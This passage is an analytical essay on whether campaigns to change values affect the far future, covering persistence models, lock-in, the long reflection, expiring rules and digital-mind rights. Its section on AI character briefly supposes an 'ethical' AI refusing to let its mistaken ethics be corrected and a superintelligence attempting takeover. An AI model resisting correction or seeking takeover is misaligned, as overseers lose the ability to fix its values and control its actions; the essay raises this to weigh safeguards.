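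Baumann divides advocacy in much the same way, into a part that helps people reflect and a part that only promotes one's own values. He thinks even the second part usually benefits both sides, because values are almost never exact opposites. Nobody wants to minimise total welfare, for instance. But groups can be rivals without having opposite aims. If two groups each want every galaxy, a convert gained by one is a loss to the other, even though neither wishes anyone harm. Baumann's reply works better for campaigns that recruit people with no strong views about distant galaxies, who are presumably the majority.

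One reader of *Considerations for growing the pie* was more cynical, saying that in their experience winners praise cooperation while arranging to take everything at the end. The reader proposed designing safeguards against this, such as software licences that prevent a project's leader from shutting out the volunteers who built it. This is a fair warning against relying on goodwill, and a reason for rival advocates to make enforceable agreements.

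Christiano also expected later reflection to undo much of what advocates achieve. He guessed that persuading a further 10 per cent of the world to share his values would raise the value of the future by less than 1 per cent through its effect on far-future values. If future people reason their way to their own conclusions, they will drop many of the opinions that today's campaigns gave them. They will drop fewer if their conclusions depend heavily on the values they started with. Baumann thinks this is often the case, because people tend to adopt the values they encounter first or those of someone they respect.

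### How long a change would last

Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models attempts to move the world into a better state that it would not otherwise have entered, in the hope that it will stay there. Suppose a campaign wins legal protection for digital minds. Its success would stop making a difference if a later government repealed the law, or from the day when another movement would have won the same law anyway.

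If such events arrive at a constant yearly rate r, the chance that the difference survives for t years is e^(−rt). Adding up that chance over all future years gives the average time it lasts:

∫ e^(−rt) dt = 1 / r

The yearly chances of the two kinds of event add up to r. If the yearly chance of repeal is 1 per cent, and the yearly chance that someone else would have got the law passed is 2 per cent, then r is 3 per cent and the campaign makes a difference for about 33 years on average.

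| Yearly rate r | Average duration | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 1 in 22,000 | Practically none |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% | Practically none |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 90% | Practically none |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 99.9% | 37% |

Expansion into space makes the rate even more important. Tarsney supposes that a civilisation spreads in all directions at a constant speed, so the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. If we ignore the delay before it sets out and treat the stars as evenly spaced, the value of a lasting improvement is proportional to

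∫ t³ e^(−rt) dt = 6 / r⁴

Dividing r by ten therefore multiplies the value by 10,000. But the cube of time grows more slowly than the exponential shrinks, so for any r above zero, the future beyond some point adds almost nothing.

Nobody knows r for a change in values, and when we average over the possibilities, an unlikely one can dominate the result. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that r is 1 per cent and a 1 per cent chance that it is one in a million. The expected duration is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or about 10,100 years, and 99 per cent of that comes from the unlikely possibility. Tarsney found something similar in the general argument for improving the far future. The argument looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but on some plausible assumptions it depends heavily on minuscule chances of enormous payoffs, and many people are unwilling to base their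 decisions on such chances.

The objection that changes wash out also assumes that values tend to return to an earlier state. Baumann considers the possibility that they behave like an ecosystem, which recovers its old balance after a disturbance. In that case, a ten-point shift in public opinion that shrank by 1 per cent a year would be less than four points after a century. Tarsney mentions another possibility, that values follow a random walk, getting better or worse by chance with no tendency to return. A one-step improvement today would then make values one step better in expectation at every later date, however unpredictable their actual path. Baumann adds that the effect might grow, because converts make further converts. The research on ploughs and the slave trade suggests that some attitudes can persist for centuries, but it covers far too short a period to show which of these patterns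 holds over thousands of years.

### What lock-in adds

If values can lock in, a change only has to survive unaided until someone makes their values permanent, rather than for a million years. Baumann makes the related point that even if the distribution of values eventually returns to an equilibrium, people whom advocates inspire now may be able to influence decisive events before then, in the coming decades and centuries.

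We can write the expected effect of a change in ideas as

expected effect = p × s × d

Here p is the chance that someone fixes a civilisation's values while the change survives, s is the share of the change that reaches whoever fixes those values, and d is how much the value of the future would differ if the whole change reached them.

To estimate p, suppose the yearly chance of lock-in is k and the yearly chance that the change disappears is r. The chance that lock-in comes first is

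p = k / (k + r)

As an illustration, imagine a campaign that persuades another 1 per cent of the world's people that digital minds deserve moral concern. If k is 0.5 per cent and r is 2 per cent, p is 0.2. The people who fix the values may be few, and may care little about public opinion, so let s be 0.1. Finally, suppose the future would be better by 0.01 if they fully shared the change, where a best feasible future is worth 1. Then

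0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0002

If the future of a surviving civilisation has an expected value of 0.1, this is as good as reducing the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points, which would be an impressive result for one campaign. But none of the three inputs comes from evidence, and each could easily be ten times too high. If all three were, the effect would be a thousand times smaller.

Under the formula, p depends heavily on when lock-in happens. If the yearly chance of lock-in were 0.05 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent, p would fall from 20 per cent to about 2.4 per cent. If people knew that lock-in would happen in exactly ten years, p would be about 82 per cent, but the campaign would have only ten years to reach the right people.

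Different values might also become fixed at different times. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* lists decisions that could become permanent after AGI, including the creation of a world government, the legal rights of digital beings and the allocation of resources in space. A campaign about digital minds might be early enough to influence one of these decisions but too late to influence another.

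### AI systems as carriers of ideas

AI could make s much larger or much smaller. AI systems that learn from human writing pick up some of the views in it, and people ask those systems for advice. An idea that is common in today's writing might therefore influence a future civilisation even if nobody there remembers who campaigned for it.

Another approach, which Baumann suggests, is to influence the values of the people who develop technology. Persuading fifty people would make no noticeable difference in a world of eight billion, but fifty people would be 5 per cent of the staff of a company that employs a thousand. Their opinions might still have little effect, because the engineers' own values would matter less if the company built a system to work out what people would value after reflection.

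AI could also change human opinion without anyone intending it. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of people hold some view, and an assistant that has learned from their writing supports it in 70 per cent of its answers. If the share of people who hold the view moves a tenth of the way towards the assistant's figure each year, it reaches 61 per cent after one year. If every new version of the assistant again supports the view ten points more often than people do, the share reaches 90 per cent after 30 years, although nobody has found a new argument for the view. People might ignore the assistant or use several that disagree. But an error in an assistant that a billion people consult would affect all of them in the same direction, so it wouldn't average out as a billion separate errors might.

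Advocates and their opponents could both use AI to persuade more people at lower cost. If every side had equally persuasive systems, none would gain an advantage, but if only one side had a persuasive system, its values would spread whether or not they were good.

### Doubts about the direction

The formula for the expected effect assumes that the change is an improvement. Let q be the probability that it is, and suppose that if it isn't, it does h times as much harm as it would otherwise have done good. The expected effect becomes

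p × s × d × [q − (1 − q) × h]

The part in square brackets can cancel everything else.

| Chance that the change is good | Harm as large as the benefit | Harm 10 times as large | Harm 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.89 | −0.01 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.45 | −4.05 |
| 80% | 0.60 | −1.20 | −19.20 |
| 55% | 0.10 | −3.95 | −44.45 |

If the possible harm is no larger than the possible benefit, someone who is 95 per cent confident that a change is in the right direction loses at most a tenth of the expected benefit. If the harm could be 100 times as large, even 99 per cent confidence is not quite enough to expect a net benefit. Improving p or s doesn't help, because a mistake can last as long as an improvement. An advocate who is only slightly more than 50 per cent confident would gain far more from checking the direction than from making the message last.

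Changing today's ideas could plausibly do much more harm than good. A campaign for digital minds might prevent their owners from mistreating them, but it might also lead people to create far more of them, some of whom would suffer. It could also make threats to torture digital minds more effective, since only people who care about the victims would give in to them. On views that weigh suffering heavily, one such result could outweigh a great deal of good.

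### How advocacy can backfire

Campaigns sometimes strengthen the other side. Baumann's example is the Westboro Baptist Church, an American congregation whose campaigning against gay people may have created more activists for gay rights. He doesn't expect the same reaction to effective altruism or to concern for animals, because people who disagree with an idea seldom fight for its exact opposite. He also observes that neither cause has an organised movement against it. That may be partly because few people have yet lost much because of either. A campaign that threatened the profits of everyone who owned digital workers would presumably face organised opposition.

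According to *Effective altruism in a non-ideal world*, utilitarian arguments can be counterproductive even if utilitarianism is correct and people can revise their values rationally. People often overestimate how well their own views will do in open debate, and those trained in moral philosophy may be especially prone to this. The essay recommends appealing to the values people already have and acknowledging their concerns, even when they seem mistaken. But an advocate who does this may win people's support for a policy without changing their underlying values.

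Ideas also change as they spread, and the versions that spread best may not be the most accurate. Suppose half of a movement's members believe that a mind's moral standing depends on what it can feel, and the other half believe the simpler idea that we should be kind to anything with a friendly face. If the first group grows by 10 per cent in each round of recruiting and the second by 20 per cent, about 99 per cent of members will hold the simpler belief after 50 rounds. They would then protect a friendly-looking robot that feels nothing and ignore a suffering program because it has no face.

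Tomasik thinks nothing reliably corrects this kind of error. People who misjudge the physical world tend to suffer for it, because they all have to survive in the same reality, but he sees no obvious equivalent that pushes people towards the values he cares about. He compares moral opinion to fashion and music. Moral realists will find this too pessimistic, since they can expect good arguments to have some influence. Even so, an advocate who wins many converts should not become much more confident, because an idea's popularity is weak evidence that it is right.

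*The Philosopher as Moral Activist* (2020) concludes that when serious harm is at stake, writers should consider what would follow from publishing an idea if it turned out to be wrong, as well as if it turned out to be right. An idea that might become permanent could do harm for the whole of the future.

### Effects nobody can foresee

The philosopher G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that nobody who weighs consequences rationally would rely on a forecast beyond a few centuries. Tarsney quotes him and adds modern evidence that experts on politics and economics often predict little better than chance, that forecasts become less accurate over longer periods, and that hardly anyone has successfully predicted events even a few centuries ahead. He thinks the main obstacle is ignorance rather than a lack of power, because someone who knew the probable results of every possible action could write a book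 of exact instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it.

Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Hilary Greaves, in a 2016 paper that Tarsney cites, distinguishes simple cases from complex ones. Holding a door open for a stranger is a simple case. It might delay them by a second, alter when they conceive a child, and so change who is alive in a thousand years, but there is no more reason to expect those later effects to be good than bad, so it seems reasonable to ignore them. In a complex case, we have particular reasons to expect good effects and particular reasons to expect bad ones, with no clear way to weigh them. The campaign for digital minds is a complex case because it might protect those minds, multiply them or expose them to threats.

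Some people conclude that our evidence doesn't support a single probability in such cases. Suppose it supports only the claim that the chance of a good effect is between 40 and 70 per cent. If the harm and the benefit would be equally large, the part in square brackets could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.4. We then can't use expected value to tell whether the campaign is better than doing nothing.

*antimonyanthony's shortform* summarises, without endorsing, the common reply that precise numbers feel arbitrary only because people find them hard to produce, and that we should still judge actions by their precise expected value as best we can. People do have to choose somehow. But when an estimate of 49 per cent gives a different answer from an estimate of 51 per cent, and the evidence favours neither figure, the calculation adds little to the guess that went into it.

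Baumann would answer that advocates don't need to foresee every effect, because people with better values will notice problems as they arise and deal with them. He also argues that a plan designed around one forecast will probably work less well if the forecast is wrong. This is a good reason to prefer teaching people to think carefully about unfamiliar minds over campaigning for a particular law about them. Doubt remains, because those people must still have the right values and keep enough influence to act on them.

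Cluelessness doesn't favour doing nothing either, since inaction also has unforeseeable effects. Curing a sick child changes the far future in ways that are just as obscure, but people can still see that the child is better off. Similarly, a campaign that improves the lives of farmed animals does good that people can observe within a few years, even if it has no effect on a post-human civilisation. A campaign meant only to influence that civilisation has no such benefit to make up for wrong guesses about p, s, d and q.

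## Keeping options open or fixing good values early

People who doubt their own judgement about the far future can leave the biggest decisions to successors who know more. But someone may make those decisions before the successors can, which is a reason to build in good values now. MacAskill's essay *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) lists proposals of both kinds, under the headings of keeping our options open and steering. He warns that he has not examined the ideas in depth and expects many to be misguided or even harmful.

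### The long reflection

Ord's *The Precipice* proposes the most ambitious plan for waiting. Humanity would first reach existential security, a state in which the risk of extinction, or of permanent collapse or tyranny, stays low. It would then hold a long reflection to work out what people really want before acting on a grand scale or taking any step that might fix the course of the future, such as redesigning human biology. Suggested lengths range from centuries to millions of years, according to *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum.

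Security has to come first because a long debate leaves plenty of time for a catastrophe. *What is existential security* quotes Ord's calculation that humanity would last 100 centuries on average if existential risk stayed at 1 per cent a century, but would have about a 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe if the risk started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth each century. At a constant 1 per cent, a 10,000-year reflection would have only a 37 per cent chance of being completed.

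MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. He compared this to thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career, because if civilisation lasts ten billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of it as five minutes is of an 80,000-hour career. AI systems would offer arguments and perhaps new moral experiences, but humans would judge them, at least at first. MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell the systems to work out what is right and then do it.

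*For A Deep Reflection*, a blog post that defends the idea, points out that if people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and that we might take factory farming. It also argues that AI could shorten the wait, because a few years of AI-assisted thought might achieve more than humans could in 1,000 years. One reader objected that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless someone checks them against the world. If each step is 95 per cent reliable, a 20-step argument has only a 36 per cent chance of being sound throughout, and thinking faster doesn't improve those odds. The reader would rather reflect and expand at the same time. That would test ideas in practice, but it could spread a mistake across many star systems before anyone noticed.

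Lukas Gloor, in an article that MichaelA quotes, doubts that leaving the choice to our descendants is worth as much as people think. He argues that a future run by careful, compassionate thinkers needs our help least. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where such people never gain control and events pass a point of no return. He still gives the argument for leaving the choice to our descendants some weight, since they might be wiser and discover dangers that we have missed.

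### Postponing one decision at a time

Most of Forethought's proposals are much more modest than a general pause. One is to have major new laws and institutions expire after a set time unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

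Forethought also suggests limits on claiming resources in space. The Sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. One option is a treaty that takes effect only when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. Another is a clause in new space laws that requires international agreement for any claim beyond the solar system. Such a clause might meet little resistance now, because hardly anyone in government expects to need it.

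Slowing the development of advanced AI would postpone many decisions at once. Two rival countries might each fear that the other would speed up in secret. Forethought hopes that spying would soon expose cheating, and that leaders would not want an economy that doubled every six months, because they might lose power in the upheaval. Limits on new chips or power stations would be easier to check than limits on software. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord said he thinks a treaty between the United States and China on superintelligence is possible.

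### Guarding an open question

A pause that relied on goodwill alone would not last long. Suppose 1,000 groups could each send probes to other stars, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of deciding to do so. The pause would have a 61 per cent chance of lasting five years, but less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 50.

Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, adds that the fear of someone else going first makes going first more tempting. He thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent this. He also thinks that before the reflection could begin, people might have to make some of the decisions it was supposed to examine. Removing the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, and thinking well enough about ethics might require enhanced brains.

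Hanson (2021) argues in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* that ordinary life keeps producing changes that nobody can afford to reverse. For example, nobody decided that cities should depend on cars, but rebuilding them would be ruinously expensive. A long reflection would have to prevent such changes for centuries, which would require a far more intrusive government than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics. People would also get used to a static world and come to think it proper. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could veto it, and the reflection might go on forever.

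The opening post of the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* describes a long reflection as rather dystopian but preferable to extinction caused by AI or a world where economic pressure reshapes emulated minds. Hanson replied that he would choose an unconstrained society of emulated minds over an eternal reflection. Another reader thought a reflection could allow changes that were extremely hard to reverse, as long as they were reversible in principle and society kept looking for the truth. Hanson answered that if any change counts as reversible, however hard it is to undo, perhaps only extinction is irreversible.

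That is a fair criticism of the wording, but a society could still forbid the few steps that would be hardest to undo, such as launching probes that nobody can recall, while letting its cities and customs change freely. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. *For A Deep Reflection* reports that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact proposal. The two sides may therefore be closer than Hanson's title suggests, although nobody in the dispute has described in detail a pause that both would accept.

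Even a narrow ban needs a guardian that nobody can overthrow, so preventing lock-in may itself require some lock-in. In space, the guardian might be a single country. In a podcast from Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity, and whether the United States could use that lead to shut rivals out of space. A country able to stop all others from claiming the stars could easily claim them itself. Dividing the power among several countries, each with a veto over any new claim, would reduce that danger but also make the pause harder to end, which Hanson fears.

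Values could drift during a long reflection. One of Hanson's readers worried that the ideas that spread best would dominate a long debate. Stocker suspects that the philosophers would defend whatever made their society possible, as Aristotle defended slavery. If people had created and destroyed trillions of conscious AI systems to reach the reflection, they would have a strong motive to conclude that those systems didn't matter. A shorter reflection would leave less time for drift, but it wouldn't remove a motive that existed from the start.

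### Building protections in

Constitutional rights are a familiar way to steer the future. Germany's constitution, written after the Nazi period, forbids any amendment that would abandon its guarantee of human dignity. But the same method can protect a wrong, as when the US Constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out any earlier amendment to that clause. That protection was temporary, and a ban took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the clause allowed.

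If almost all future beings are digital, as Forethought expects, early decisions about their rights could matter enormously. They might be given the right not to suffer, to be switched off on request, to earn wages, to own property or to vote. Digital minds may never campaign for such rights, because Forethought expects the companies that build and own them to train them not to. But granting too many rights too early could make it easier for AI systems to escape human control. MacAskill says he doesn't know what the right arrangement would be, and this is one of the areas where he most favours temporary commitments.

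Delaying decisions leaves some outcomes to be settled by default. If no government legislates, digital minds will remain property, and whoever reaches a star system first will probably keep it. Forethought thinks there may be only a few years between when leaders realise that large-scale space settlement is coming and when it starts. *Time to Think about ASI Constitutions* similarly argues for drafting the guiding principles of a superintelligent system early, because there may be too little time once AI reaches human level.

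### The character of AI systems

Some AI developers already publish documents about how their systems should behave. According to Forethought's *AI character is a big deal*, two of these documents, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, have drawn attention to whether AI systems should be "obedient" or "ethical". In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) consider this choice one of the most valuable things people can work on today, partly because early decisions about character may shape later ones.

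An obedient AI system keeps options open for whoever gives it orders, because it will change its behaviour if they change their minds about ethics. But they could also order it to help them seize power, which would end everyone else's options. An ethical system might refuse to help, but if its ethics were mistaken, it might also refuse to let anyone correct them. One proposal in Forethought's 2025 essay would require AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, which fixes much less than a complete set of values.

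Another possibility is to give AI systems a good method of moral reasoning instead of a fixed moral view. MacAskill would like them to be uncertain about ethics and motivated to do whatever turns out to be best. He thinks this is easier to get right, since a system with a slightly wrong method might correct it, whereas one with a slightly wrong moral view would be more likely to preserve it. Such correction depends on reflection tending towards good values, which Carlsmith's galaxy Joe gives some reason to doubt. MacAskill also thinks companies are unlikely to build such systems. They want products that make predictable judgements and avoid controversy, and a system that might revise its ethics would be harder to control.

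Some safeguards don't require anyone to resolve ethical questions first. In the 2026 interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill recommends making superintelligent systems very averse to risk, paying them for their work, and creating institutions that let humans make credible contracts with them. A risk-averse system with a secure income would have less reason to attempt a takeover, even if its values were very different from ours.

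### One rule under both approaches

Suppose a world treaty protects every digital mind that reports having feelings and lets owners do as they like with the rest. The treaty covers every digital mind that can suffer only if all such minds report having feelings. Otherwise, many minds suffer without protection. The treaty's drafters can make the rule permanent or let it expire after 30 years.

| | The authors are right | The authors are wrong |
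|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule | Protection lasts, even if owners later want to end it | The silent minds suffer for as long as civilisation lasts |
| 30-year rule | Owners may get rid of the protection when it expires | People who have learned more may extend protection to the silent minds |

Let c be the chance that people correct a wrong rule when it comes up for renewal, and let l be the chance that they abandon a right one. If they reconsider the rule every 30 years indefinitely, the original version eventually stops mattering, and the share of the time for which the rule is right approaches

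c / (c + l)

A permanent rule does better in the long run only if its authors' chance of being right is higher than this.

| Conditions at each renewal | c | l | Share of the time the renewable rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have learned more and can act on it | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| Learning and lobbying are evenly matched | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Owners have most of the influence | 20% | 40% | 33% |

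Under the first set of conditions, authors with a 70 per cent chance of being right should choose the 30-year rule, while those with a 95 per cent chance should make theirs permanent. If owners have most of the influence, even authors with a 50 per cent chance would do better with a permanent rule. So the choice depends on who will have power at the renewals as well as on how wise the authors are. If companies train digital minds never to complain, l could be high and c low. But the people who wrote past laws on slavery were often sure of themselves, so today's authors have reason to lower their estimate of their own chances.

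The formula leaves out the possibility that someone uses a renewal to impose a permanent rule of their own. If the chance of that were 1 per cent at each renewal, it would be more likely than not to happen within about 2,100 years.

An expiry date may not restore the original choice either. If the rule gave digital minds the vote, they might outnumber humans by the time it expired, and would be unlikely to vote away their own rights. If it left them as property, their owners would have had 30 years to build an industry that depended on them. Calendar time could also be a poor measure, because a mind that ran 1,000 times faster than a human brain would experience those 30 years as 30,000. Forethought suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation.

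Another option is to split the rule, permanently banning the torment of any mind that might be able to suffer but setting 30-year terms for ownership, wages and votes. If the ban turned out to be unnecessary, the main loss might be some work that machines could have done more cheaply, whereas a permanent mistake about votes could decide who controls the future. Even so, later generations would have to interpret "torment" for minds nobody has yet imagined, and a powerful owner could use a narrow definition to get around the ban.

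### Aiming for a good intermediate state

MacAskill's more recent proposal is to aim for a viatopia, which he defines in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He thinks people can identify a good position for society without knowing where it should end up, just as a teenager who has no career in mind can see that an education will help. He contrasts this with designing a utopia, which past generations did confidently and badly, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives little guidance when many enormous problems arrive together. The long reflection is one possible viatopia. Another is the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue their own ideals and anyone is free to leave.

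A footnote in the newsletter version, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. A society with a 60 per cent chance of a best feasible future and a 40 per cent chance of a future worth about zero would qualify, because its expected value would be about 0.6 of the best. Even a tiny chance of a terrible enough future could disqualify a society.

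By this definition, a viatopia doesn't have to keep many options open. A society that had irrevocably adopted the right values would qualify, while one drifting towards tyranny would not, even if it could still become anything. MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs draws on both approaches, since it includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible and having enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements.

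He also lists things he expects to be useful whatever future people want, such as material abundance, advanced technology and the ability to avoid war. But someone who fears that settling space would multiply suffering might prefer a civilisation without the technology to do it.

One reader objected that there is no "we" to steer towards a viatopia, since most people are unwilling or unable to have the discussion. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are too flawed to build extremely powerful technologies, partly because they are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad, and that fixing these flaws would take a long process that might fail. If that is right, a few years of AI-assisted reflection might not be enough, because the people judging the results would still have the same flaws.

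Another reader wondered whether society should keep its answers provisional forever, in case it finds better ones. Stocker asks why people who had enjoyed 10,000 years of philosophy would ever want to stop. But an intermediate state gets much of its value from the futures it leads to. On a linear view of value, people who stayed on Earth debating while distant galaxies drifted out of reach would achieve almost none of the possible value, even if every generation debated better than the last.
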